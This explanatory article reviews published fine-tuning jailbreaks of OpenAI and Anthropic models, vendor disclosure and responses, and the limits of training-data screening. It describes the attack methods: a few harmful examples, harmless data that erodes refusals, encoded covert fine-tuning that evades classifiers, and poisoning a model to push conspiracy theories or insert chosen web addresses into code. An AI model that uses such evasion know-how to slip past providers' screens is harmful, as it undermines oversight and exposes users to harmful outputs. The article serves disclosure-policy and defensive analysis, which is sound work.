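# How vendors were notified of fine-tuning API jailbreaks, and how well their fixes worked

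## How a fine-tuning service works and where the provider can intervene

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a small set of specialised examples. Companies such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sell it as a service. A customer uploads examples through a paid interface, the company trains a private copy of its model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. The customer never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. From 2023 onwards, researchers showed that customers could use these services to remove a model's safety behaviour, in some cases with harmful examples encoded so that the company's filters could not read them. The researchers told the companies, which changed some of their defences, and researchers then tested which weaknesses remained.

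Most customers pay for fine-tuning for ordinary, legitimate reasons. When OpenAI opened the service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it gave the examples of a model that always answers in German, one that reliably formats code, and one that keeps to a company's brand voice. Early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90%, because training had built the instructions into the model's weights.

### Why fine-tuning weakens refusals

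A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection that includes plenty of harmful material. The developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests, using examples of such requests paired with refusals, and human ratings that favour harmless answers. After this refusal training, the model declines to write malware, for example, but still helps with ordinary programming. Most of what it learned earlier stays in the weights, and refusal training changes what the model does with it.

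Fine-tuning alters those same weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote the training objective in one line:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here θ is the weights after refusal training and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the customer's *m* examples has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the customer wants. Fine-tuning looks for the change to the weights that makes the customer's answers as probable as possible, given the messages that precede them. The minus sign and the logarithm make the penalty larger for less probable words. A word in a wanted answer adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about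 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

The training loss is summed over only the customer's examples. It has no term for preserving refusals, so training can remove them without increasing the loss as long as the customer's answers become more probable. A model that has just been through refusal training also gives a very low probability to helpful answers to harmful requests. A few examples of such answers therefore produce a large loss, and training pushes the model strongly away from refusing.

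Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples also makes a model comply with harmful requests that were not in the customer's file. Qi and colleagues found that after training on ten such examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 88.8% of a separate set of harmful requests, up from 1.8%. With Llama 2, whose weights Meta has published, five updates to the weights raised the figure from 0.3% to 50%. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, and Qi and colleagues took this asymmetry as a sign that refusal training makes only "relatively surface-level changes". *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same team, says that fine-tuning removes the safeguards on what the model could already do and does not teach it new misconduct. This explanation is plausible because five updates can hardly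 teach a model eleven kinds of prohibited behaviour, but it is inferred from the models' behaviour and not from an examination of their weights.

Harmless data can have a milder version of the same effect. Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers that researchers use to make models more helpful. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of harmful test requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass through Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened Llama 2's refusals further, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so for either model. The paper offers two possible explanations without deciding between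 them. New training may overwrite earlier training, or training a model to be helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. The effect is not limited to models from 2023. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests that again found purely harmless examples can weaken refusals.

A provider must therefore consider careless customers as well as hostile ones. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for school pupils, assumes it will still refuse harmful requests and never tests whether it does. The firm's training file contains no harmful content, so a search for such content won't flag it.

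### One job from upload to use

Suppose an insurer wants a model that answers letters in its house style. It collects 300 customer questions and the replies its staff wrote. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a job needs at least ten examples, and 50 is a sensible number to start with. The insurer puts one conversation on each line of a file, uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts the job.

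Once a customer uploads a training file, the provider can screen the data, meaning it can check the example questions and the replies the customer wants, and refuse to train on them. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it passed training data through its Moderation API, a general classifier for harmful text, and through a second system built on GPT-4. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its Azure cloud, also checks the data automatically. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft does not charge for it. The customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Screening has a drawback for honest customers, because the provider must read their private records and trade secrets. It is also limited, because the provider can judge the text of the examples but not yet their effect on the model. If the examples are encoded, the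 provider can see the characters but not what they mean.

Training runs on the provider's machines. The GPT-3.5 service that Qi and colleagues used let customers set only the number of passes through the data, and the provider controlled everything else. The provider can stop a job or change what it optimises. For example, it can mix its own refusal examples into the customer's file, so that the objective above also rewards refusing. Training is the only stage at which the provider can prevent refusals from eroding, rather than just detect the erosion.

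After training, the provider can test the model before the customer may use it. OpenAI assesses the new model in 13 categories, including hateful content, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, which the guide does not list. If too many of the examined answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft also evaluates trained models for harmful responses before deployment. A pre-release test can catch careless customers whom data screening cannot, because it examines the model instead of the training file. But the provider learns only how the model answers the test questions, and the model may behave differently on others.

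After release, every request from the insurer's customers and every answer still passes through the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor use. In its post on fine-tuning for GPT-4o, OpenAI promised continuous automated safety tests of fine-tuned models and monitoring of how customers use them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* gives the fullest public description of such monitoring, but it covers GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning by email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer until further checks have finished, or block a single end user of the customer's product. All this enforcement currently concerns suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It is unclear how much of it applies to fine-tuned models,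 because the models that OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning belong to the older GPT-4.1 family.

### When the services opened

Providers added these checks at different times. OpenAI had previously offered fine-tuning for its older GPT-3 base models, and it extended the offer to GPT-3.5 Turbo on August 22, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). Fine-tuning for GPT-4o launched a year later, on August 20, 2024, the date of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes fine-tuning for GPT-4o customization generally available* (2024). *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), gives the months of the launches in between. They also used their own fine-tuning jobs and earlier research to work out which checks each service appeared to have.

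| Model | Fine-tuning opened | Checks that Bowen and colleagues inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | August 2023 | None beyond the model's own refusals |
| GPT-4 | November 2023, selected customers | Data screening |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Data screening and pre-release test |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Data screening and pre-release test |

The entry for GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicts OpenAI's launch announcement, which described two layers of data screening. OpenAI does not publish full details of its checks, so outsiders whose files are all accepted cannot tell whether the screening is lenient or absent. Qi and colleagues, whose harmful examples were also accepted, assumed that OpenAI did screen the data but had set the screen conservatively.

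In January 2024, a Stanford HAI brief listed Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon alongside OpenAI as companies that offered ways to fine-tune their models or had announced plans to. The brief does not separate working services from plans, so it does not show whether Google or Anthropic had launched a service by then. OpenAI has since begun to leave the business, and started closing its self-serve platform in May 2026 on the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

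### What changes when the weights are public

Meta instead publishes the weights of its Llama models, and anyone who accepts the licence can download them and train them on their own machine. Meta therefore cannot screen the training data, alter the training run, test the finished model or monitor its use. Its only remaining control is the licence. Qi and colleagues suggest that a licence could require users to run safety tests before they pass on a modified model, but concede that such terms are difficult to enforce against hostile users.

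A handful of examples was enough to remove refusals from both open and closed models, at least for the models of 2023. Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning services bring closed models much closer to open ones in risk, but this overstates the similarity, because a company that hosts its model can still intervene afterwards. OpenAI can block a fine-tuned model, close an account, or tighten its screening for all customers overnight, while Meta cannot recall a file that people have already copied. A provider that hosts the model can therefore act on a researcher's report before the public reads it, whereas a company that has released the weights can only improve its next model.

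### How researchers count success and failure

Most of the evidence on attacks and defences uses two measures. The harmfulness rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, as scored by a judge, usually another language model. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check wrongly flags.

Suppose a provider's testers send 200 harmful requests to a fine-tuned model, and the judge finds that the model fulfilled 30 of them, a harmfulness rate of 15%. In the same month, 1,000 customers upload harmless training files, and data screening rejects 20 of them, a false-positive rate of 2%. If ten hostile customers also upload files and the screen catches nine, the provider has rejected 29 files, 20 of them harmless. When hostile customers are rare, even an accurate screen can reject mostly harmless files.

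This is probably why providers hesitate to make their screens stricter. Bowen and colleagues suspect this of OpenAI but call it speculation. Customer complaints also support this explanation. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini, although it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and its public moderation model had flagged none of the entries. If the account is accurate, the rejection was a false positive, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

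Harmfulness rates from different papers can't be compared directly, because the papers use different requests and scoring methods. Qi and colleagues put 330 requests in 11 categories to each model, had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5, and counted only the answers that scored 5. If the judge in the invented example had given a 4 to another 50 answers, counting those too would raise the model's rate from 15% to 40%. Bowen and colleagues used 50 requests of six kinds and a judge that marks each answer between 0 and 1 for how specific and convincing it is. They reported the rise in the average mark, so a rise of 0.4 does not mean a harmfulness rate of 40%.

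The baseline can vary even within one paper. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning, using the same requests and judge each time, and got 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%, depending on the system prompt. The safest comparison is therefore between a model before and after a change, in the same study and under the same conditions.

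## What researchers reported to vendors and what the vendors did

Between October 2023 and February 2025, five teams of researchers published successful attacks on commercial fine-tuning services. Four say they told the vendor before publishing. The vendors have published almost nothing about these reports, so most public information about the notices, replies and any fixes comes from a few sentences in each team's paper.

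### The five cases

Qi and colleagues sent OpenAI their results before publishing them in October 2023. In their paper's introduction, they give no date for this and mention no reply, and write only that OpenAI may use the findings to make its service safer. Stricter data screening could plausibly prevent their main attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which used ten openly harmful examples. But they had also removed the model's refusals with ten examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic, so OpenAI learned of a problem that searching for harmful text would not solve. The team released code for repeating the experiments and predicted that vendors would keep improving their screening while attackers found new ways to disguise their data.

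OpenAI opened fine-tuning for its stronger model, GPT-4, to selected customers in November 2023. That same month, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) described an attack on it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the part of refusal training that uses human ratings. The researchers had worked with OpenAI in a red-teaming effort, in which a company lets outsiders attack its system and report what they find. After training on 340 examples, GPT-4 fulfilled 56 of 59 harmful test requests (94.9%), up from four (6.8%). A member of the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, and counted partly harmful answers as harmful. The model lost almost none of its ability, scoring 81.3% on MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge, against 82.0% before.

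Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which by their account then added mitigations. When the researchers reran their method, OpenAI filtered out some harmful prompts, which made the attack harder, but their training examples still passed.

By December, OpenAI's screening blocked the training file containing those examples, as Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. They work at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, and had no part in the original attack. This is the only fix in the five cases that a second team has confirmed. OpenAI may have improved its screening in general, or it may have only made the screening recognise this one file. Either way, all of FAR AI's own attacks on GPT-4 still worked.

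In one of those attacks, Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on harmless data alone, which raised its harmfulness rate on 520 harmful requests from 0.8% to 80.8%. The higher figure depends on wording the requests to invite an answer. With plain wording, the model fulfilled only 3.5% of them, so it could have looked safe in a simple test. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4 to give out private email addresses, and it gave correct ones for at least 10 of 20 AI researchers.

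It is unclear whether FAR AI warned OpenAI before publishing its findings. In the main text of their paper, Pelrine and colleagues thank OpenAI for the credits that paid for experiments, so OpenAI had some contact with the team but may not have seen the results. Neither the main text nor *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), the post announcing the work on December 20, mentions prior notice. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's founder, discussed the work in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Exploitable by Default*. He said that if his team found a flaw in a leading model it would "definitely tell the developer first", and that somewhere between four weeks and three months of notice seemed right to him. He was describing his general practice and didn't say what happened in this case. FAR AI published the datasets from its experiments with the paper. The team reports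 no reply from OpenAI, and I know of none.

Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, gave the longest notice on record, telling OpenAI more than 90 days before they released their results in June 2024. They had early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning through OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and worked closely with the company throughout. The attacker encodes both the harmful training data and the later conversations. The fine-tuned GPT-4 fulfilled 99.4% of 520 harmful requests when they were encoded and refused all of them in plain English. The original GPT-4 had fulfilled 0.6%. The paper describes the method in detail.

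They report no changes by OpenAI during those 90 days. They note that nobody could launch the attack at the time, because OpenAI let only trusted commercial partners fine-tune GPT-4. But OpenAI had limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to selected customers since it first offered it, so the limit was probably not a response to their report. The limit also protected only GPT-4, and two months after the paper came out, OpenAI made fine-tuning for the newer GPT-4o generally available.

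Only *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives exact dates for its disclosure. The team told OpenAI about their attack on January 17, 2025, and filed it as a security bug on January 23. On February 21, OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid them a bug bounty, though the paper doesn't give the amount. The paper appeared that month, within six weeks of the first message. After training on harmless data, GPT-4o fulfilled 57% of 300 harmful requests, up from 8.6%, and Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku fulfilled 72%, up from 1.3%. The paper explains how the team built the training data and includes examples.

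Kazdan and colleagues also obtained the closest thing to a vendor statement. A responsible person at OpenAI endorsed a sentence saying that the fine-tuning team had seen the work before publication, confirmed that it understood the vulnerability, and given permission to publish. The sentence does not mention a fix, so OpenAI may have already dealt with the flaw by then, or it may have been content to let the paper appear while the flaw was open.

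All the accounts of fixes in these cases therefore come from researchers. Zhan and colleagues describe the new filtering, Pelrine and colleagues describe the blocked file, and OpenAI has not described either change itself. Kazdan and colleagues also found that a method that had worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 failed on GPT-4o. They hypothesized that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly.

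### Anthropic, Amazon and Google

Anthropic endorsed a similar sentence, which says that the researchers shared the work and that Anthropic understood the vulnerability and permitted publication. Kazdan and colleagues give no exact date for this notice, saying only that they contacted both companies soon after the discovery.

The researchers had trained Claude through Amazon's cloud, AWS, so their training data went to Amazon's service, but their disclosure statement names only OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic may have passed the report on to Amazon. If it did not, Amazon would have learned of the problem only when the paper was published.

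Google also sold fine-tuning at the time. The team mentions Google's limit on training file size but did not test the service, and it does not report contacting Google. Its closing statement says it hopes publishing will forewarn other providers, which would include Google. The other four teams attacked no commercial service except OpenAI's, so there is no public record of how any other vendor handles a report of this kind from start to finish.

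### How OpenAI's rules treat such reports

OpenAI publicly lists an email address and a page on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies, where researchers can report flaws. The bounty pays $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, and up to $20,000. For flaws within its scope, OpenAI promises to respond promptly, to fix confirmed problems in a timely manner, and to credit the first person to report a problem that leads to a change.

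OpenAI treats model-safety flaws differently. Under a November 2025 copy of its bounty rules, it does not pay for reports of jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its refusal training, because such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It sends people who find them to a separate feedback form, where its researchers can use the reports to improve the model, but it does not promise a fix. It extends legal protection to good-faith research on these problems, and in "some very limited cases" it may reward academic work on model safety that researchers submit by email.

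OpenAI may have paid Kazdan and colleagues under that exception, or because it counted a weakness in its fine-tuning service as a security flaw. The rules may also have been different in January 2025. The payment shows that OpenAI took the report seriously, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would pay the next researcher.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, and fine-tuning is not on the list. OpenAI may still reward a researcher, case by case, for a flaw outside the listed categories if it offers a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A training file that gets past the screen might qualify, since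 OpenAI can block the file. A flaw like the one Halawi and colleagues found probably would not, because nobody could name a discrete step that would remove it.

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in private campaigns. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got a model to answer all five of its test questions on biological safety. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. OpenAI can act on the reports from such a campaign, but the agreement keeps those reports from other vendors and outside researchers. The prize was also only for a prompt, so a flaw in the fine-tuning service would not win it.

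OpenAI's public bounty also requires researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. SecurityWeek reports that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules as the security programme, with several additions. OpenAI's general coordinated disclosure policy sets no deadline and does not mention model safety.

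Security specialists give a known software flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to the same problem. OpenAI can assign these numbers to flaws in its own products, but its *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks and other model-safety problems. Customers therefore have no CVE entry to check to find out whether OpenAI has dealt with covert malicious fine-tuning.

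### A deadline without a patch

In ordinary computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer and waits before publishing. According to Gleave, the wait usually lasts between a few weeks and a few months. This works because the developer can use the time to write a patch, and the publication date gives them a reason to hurry. Once users have installed the patch, publication does little harm.

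Gleave argues that vendors cannot fix many flaws in AI systems quickly. Some need a new training run, and others need new research that may take years. He gives fine-tuning as an example and expects no good solution in the near term. A vendor that receives 90 days' notice of such a flaw cannot remove it in that time, and a researcher who waits for a complete fix may wait indefinitely.

Zhan and colleagues' case ran much like a software bug report. They told OpenAI, OpenAI changed its filters, and within weeks another team confirmed that the training file no longer passed. Halawi and colleagues consider earlier fine-tuning attacks fairly straightforward to defend against by screening the data, mixing in refusal examples, testing the trained model and monitoring its use. They argue that all of these defences fail against their covert method, so reporting it could not have led to a similar fix.

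OpenAI's one complete remedy was to stop offering fine-tuning for its most capable models or to restrict it further. Gleave thought locking down access was probably the best a vendor could do, and Halawi and colleagues suggested limiting fine-tuning to trusted partners for models far more capable than the open ones. A deadline can therefore still push a vendor to make a commercial decision about the service, though not a technical repair. That decision takes days, so three months is ample. For flaws of this kind, the length of notice matters less than whether the vendor says what it has decided, which OpenAI has not done in any of the five cases.

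The OpenAI bounty also gives OpenAI control over the publication date. In software, researchers can publish when the notice period ends, even if the developer has done nothing. Under OpenAI's rules, researchers must wait for authorisation, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days. Halawi and colleagues, who followed the conventions of responsible disclosure, describe giving notice, not asking permission. Kazdan and colleagues accepted the bounty and report that they had permission to publish.

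### The case for publishing and the reply to it

Halawi and colleagues justify publication on the ground that the vulnerability "will exist whether or not we report it", and say that early disclosure makes companies more likely to deploy future models safely. Their experiments support disclosing early. GPT-4 could learn the encoding used in their method, but the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and they conclude that more capable models may be more exposed. A warning in 2024, when few customers could fine-tune GPT-4, was therefore less risky than the same warning would have been after a much stronger model had gone on general sale.

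The strongest reply is that a flaw does harm only when somebody knows how to use it. Publishing covert malicious fine-tuning gave attackers a method they could try on any service with similar defences, with no patch expected soon, whereas a software flaw published after its patch no longer works on updated machines. Gleave accepts part of this. He expected his own team's publication to cause slightly more attacks and to give less skilled attackers ideas they would not otherwise have had. He was less worried about states and other capable adversaries, because FAR AI had only tried obvious things. Halawi and colleagues cannot make that argument as strongly, since their method was not obvious. They also could not count on access staying restricted for long, because OpenAI decided who had it.

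There are good answers to the reply, though they don't fully refute it. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that another team had published a similar scheme in 2023, using prompts instead of fine-tuning, so the idea was already partly public. Gleave adds that these flaws have done limited harm so far, and that far more people could work on defences outside the AI companies than inside them. Vendors whom nobody thought to warn can learn about a flaw from a paper, as Google could from the one by Kazdan and colleagues. Gleave also thinks that lawmakers need to know how safe these models are while they decide how to regulate them, and that companies have a strong incentive to play the problems down. The thin record of OpenAI's responses partly supports his point about incentives, since the public would know almost nothing about these flaws if the researchers had kept quiet.

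Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Gleave, is more cautious. He had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and found that it would act as a fraudster in a conversation with a victim. He reported this, but the same prompt kept working in later versions. He waited about a year, until a new version began to refuse, before going public, and he withheld the variations that still worked. His approach suits a prompt that a vendor can eventually train its model to refuse. For a flaw in fine-tuning, it could mean waiting for years while other vendors remain uninformed.

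Gleave suggests that a researcher can report that an attack works without releasing the prompt, or can publish in a dry academic style that few criminals will read. He also imagines a government agency that would receive such reports and decide which to make public. Halawi and colleagues' argument justifies disclosing that the flaw exists and how well the attack worked, since a vendor can plan its defences from that information. It is a weaker justification for publishing every step, which helps attackers most. The best reason for sharing details is that others can then check a vendor's fix, as FAR AI did with Zhan and colleagues' training file, but researchers can send a file to other researchers on request instead of posting it publicly.

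### The notification record

The harmfulness rates below do not rank the attacks, because the tests differ.

| Study | Harmfulness rate before and after | Reporting channel | Notice before publication | Response on record, and who reports it | Published with the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 1.8% to 88.8% | Direct contact with OpenAI | Yes, length not stated | None | Code |
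| Zhan and colleagues, November 2023 | GPT-4: 6.8% to 94.9% | Red-teaming with OpenAI | Yes, length not stated | New filtering, according to the team; a block on its training file, according to Pelrine and colleagues | Description of the method |
| Pelrine and colleagues, December 2023 | GPT-4: 0.8% to 80.8% | None stated | None stated | None | Datasets |
| Halawi and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4: 0.6% to 99.4%, with encoded requests | OpenAI's red-teaming programme | More than 90 days | No fix; access limited to trusted partners, according to the team | Detailed description of the method |
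| Kazdan and colleagues, February 2025 | GPT-4o: 8.6% to 57%; Claude 3 Haiku: 1.3% to 72% | Direct report and security bug at OpenAI; direct contact with Anthropic | At most six weeks for OpenAI; not stated for Anthropic | Bounty from OpenAI, according to the team; permission to publish, in statements that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed; no fix | Description of the method, with examples |

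## Screening the training data

The only fix confirmed by a second team was a change in data screening, OpenAI's block on the training file from Zhan and colleagues. Screening is the provider's earliest defence and probably the easiest to change, since the provider can adjust a filter without retraining its model. How well it works depends on what the filter can detect and how many false alarms the provider will accept.

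### How a screen reaches its decision

A data screen combines a classifier with a rule. The classifier, a program trained to recognise harmful text, scores every training example, often separately for each kind of harm, and flags any example with a score above a cut-off. The rule determines whether the flags are enough to reject the whole job. Halawi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI rejected a file if even one example was flagged.

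Under such a rule, even a weak classifier can stop an openly harmful file. Suppose it recognises only 17% of harmful examples and judges each one independently. A file of ten harmful examples gets through only if the classifier misses all ten, which has a probability of 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. For a file of 100, the probability is below one in 100 million. The rule also hurts honest customers, because one false positive is enough to reject a harmless file.

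Providers can soften the rule by tolerating a few flags before rejecting a job, or by deleting the flagged examples and training on the rest. Deletion disrupts customers less, but it is a weaker defense. The classifier that flagged 17% of harmful examples would leave about 83 in a file of 100, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

### What OpenAI's screening caught

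Four teams tested OpenAI's screening with harmful data between 2023 and 2024.

| Published | Model | Training data | Result of OpenAI's screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 openly harmful examples | Flagged none |
| Zhan and colleagues, November 2023 | GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | Passed, even after OpenAI's first mitigations |
| FAR AI, December 2023 | GPT-4 | The file from Zhan and colleagues | Blocked |
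| Halawi and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Openly harmful examples | 99% flagged, job rejected |
| Halawi and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Encoded harmful examples | Passed |

Qi and colleagues had checked by hand that all 100 of their examples were harmful. After OpenAI's screening let the examples through, the team tried other tools on them. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Google's Perspective API flagged 4% and 17%, and the open-source classifier Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. Developers built Perspective and Detoxify to find abusive comments, and a polite request for help with a crime contains no abuse. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a scoring guide, gave all 100 examples the highest harm score.

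OpenAI's screening therefore probably failed because of its settings rather than missing technology. OpenAI had already announced a GPT-4 layer, and it would have rejected this file if it had rejected every file with a single flag from the public tool. Still, the test does not show that OpenAI could simply have adopted the GPT-4 judge. All 100 examples were harmful, so the test did not measure how many harmless examples the judge would have flagged.

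### Two accounts of one file

The second and third rows of the table seem to contradict each other, most likely because OpenAI tightened its screening again between the two tests. The passing result comes from the November 2023 first version of the paper by Zhan and colleagues, which describes the checks "at the time of writing". FAR AI published its finding in December.

It is less clear what OpenAI had changed by November. When Zhan and colleagues reran their method, OpenAI filtered "certain input prompts that are harmful". If these were the example requests in a training file, OpenAI had already tightened its data screening, though not enough to stop the 340 examples. If they were requests sent to the finished model, OpenAI first monitored how the model was used and tightened its data screening later. The team adds that the filter made it harder to remove refusals through fine-tuning,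 which slightly favours the first reading.

Zhan and colleagues tested GPT-4 fine-tuning before its release, as invited red-teamers, and OpenAI may have applied different checks to their account than to FAR AI's, though only OpenAI could confirm this. If it did, the block in December would not show that anything had changed after November.

A control test by Halawi and colleagues suggests that OpenAI's screening of GPT-4 fine-tuning jobs had become effective against openly harmful data. To check that their encoding explained why harmful data had passed the screen, they submitted their harmful examples unencoded. OpenAI flagged 99% of them and rejected the job.

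The 0% figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 99% figure is for GPT-4, so the rise does not measure how much OpenAI improved in those eight months. OpenAI may have screened data for the older model more leniently. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that a file that passed for GPT-3.5 failed for all the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. This suggests that OpenAI's screening varied by model, and that stricter screening for new models did not automatically extend to the model on which Qi and colleagues had reported the problem. It does not prove that OpenAI would have accepted harmful data for GPT-3.5, because the customer considers the file harmless.

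### Data the classifier cannot read

The encoded version of Halawi and colleagues' data passed because the classifier could not decode it. Halawi and colleagues argue that a provider that rejected every abnormal-looking file would struggle to define normal data without excluding legitimate customers. A ban on text that isn't English, for example, would have excluded a use that OpenAI itself advertised, a model that always answers in German. Many companies also have good reasons to train on part numbers, machine logs or formats that only they use. Halawi and colleagues also argue that a determined attacker would get around such a rule.

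A provider could instead give a sample of the file to a strong language model and ask it to work out the encoding. Halawi and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-4 and 25 examples, and it failed. They expected that more capable models or better prompts might succeed, and pointed out that models can read ever longer inputs, so a provider could include more examples. But more capable models can also learn harder encodings, as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 showed. The experiment can't show whether better models help the screen more than they help the attacker, and that question is still open. A customer could also put instructions in the file to mislead the model that reads it.

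The fine-tuned model itself can read the encoding, because the customer has trained it to. When Halawi and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-4 whether its own encoded answers to harmful requests were harmful, it flagged 99.2% of them, compared with 4.2% for the original GPT-4. But nearly all of the answers were harmful, so a model that flagged everything would have scored just as well. A more informative test used answers from an earlier stage of the training, when the model fulfilled only about a quarter of encoded harmful requests. On these, the fine-tuned model's verdicts on the encoded text agreed with the original GPT-4's verdicts on the decoded text 95% of the time.

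These tests used the model's answers, not the training file, but the team suggests that the same approach could detect harmful training data. After training, the new model would read the file it was trained on as a second screening. The provider would therefore pay for the training before it knew whether to reject the job. More seriously, it would be relying on a model that a possibly hostile customer had just trained. Halawi and colleagues warn that the customer could also train the model to refuse to make such judgements, so the check might give a false sense of security.

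### Harmful training without harmful text

Screening also fails when the training file contains nothing explicitly harmful. Qi and colleagues ran their ten examples without explicitly toxic content through the same tools as the 100 openly harmful ones. No tool flagged any of the ten, including the GPT-4 judge that had caught all 100 harmful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled none of the harmful requests before training on the ten examples and up to 87.3% afterwards. The team had written the examples to weaken refusals, so a better classifier might have detected that intention.

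No classifier could detect an intention to weaken a model's refusals in ordinary data. FAR AI's harmless training data passed OpenAI's screening and removed most of GPT-4's refusals. Amazon's service likewise accepted the harmless data that Kazdan and colleagues used to weaken Claude 3 Haiku's refusals. A provider cannot tighten its screening to block such files without also rejecting ordinary customers' data.

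Qi and colleagues' tests showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They also conclude that an attacker who knows this might look for the harmless data that weakens refusals most. They reasonably call this a fundamental challenge to screening, because a check that judges each example on its own would correctly pass all of them.

Some harmful training data also falls outside the categories that a general classifier covers. FAR AI trained GPT-4 to promote conspiracy theories, and the share of truthful answers to open questions on the topics used in training fell from 100% to 6.6%. In another experiment, it trained GPT-4 to insert a web address that the team chose into the code it wrote. OpenAI accepted the data in both cases. Microsoft checks training data on Azure for four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. A false claim about history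 or a misleading web address in code can fall outside all four.

### What a strict screen costs honest customers

Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags a harmless example with probability *f*, and that one flag is enough to reject a job. A harmless file of *n* examples passes only if the classifier gets all of them right. If its errors are independent, the probability of that is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the probability that the provider rejects the harmless job is:

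$$P(\text{rejection}) = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

The values of *f* in this table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any provider's classifier. They are rates per example, not per file.

| Examples in the harmless file | *f* = 0.001% | *f* = 0.01% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 39.3% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

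If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless example in 10,000, the insurer from the first section, with its 300 letters, is unlikely to have its job rejected. A customer with 10,000 examples would more likely than not be rejected. The last row shows the largest training file that OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* allows. To keep the risk of rejection at 1% for that file, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless example in five million.

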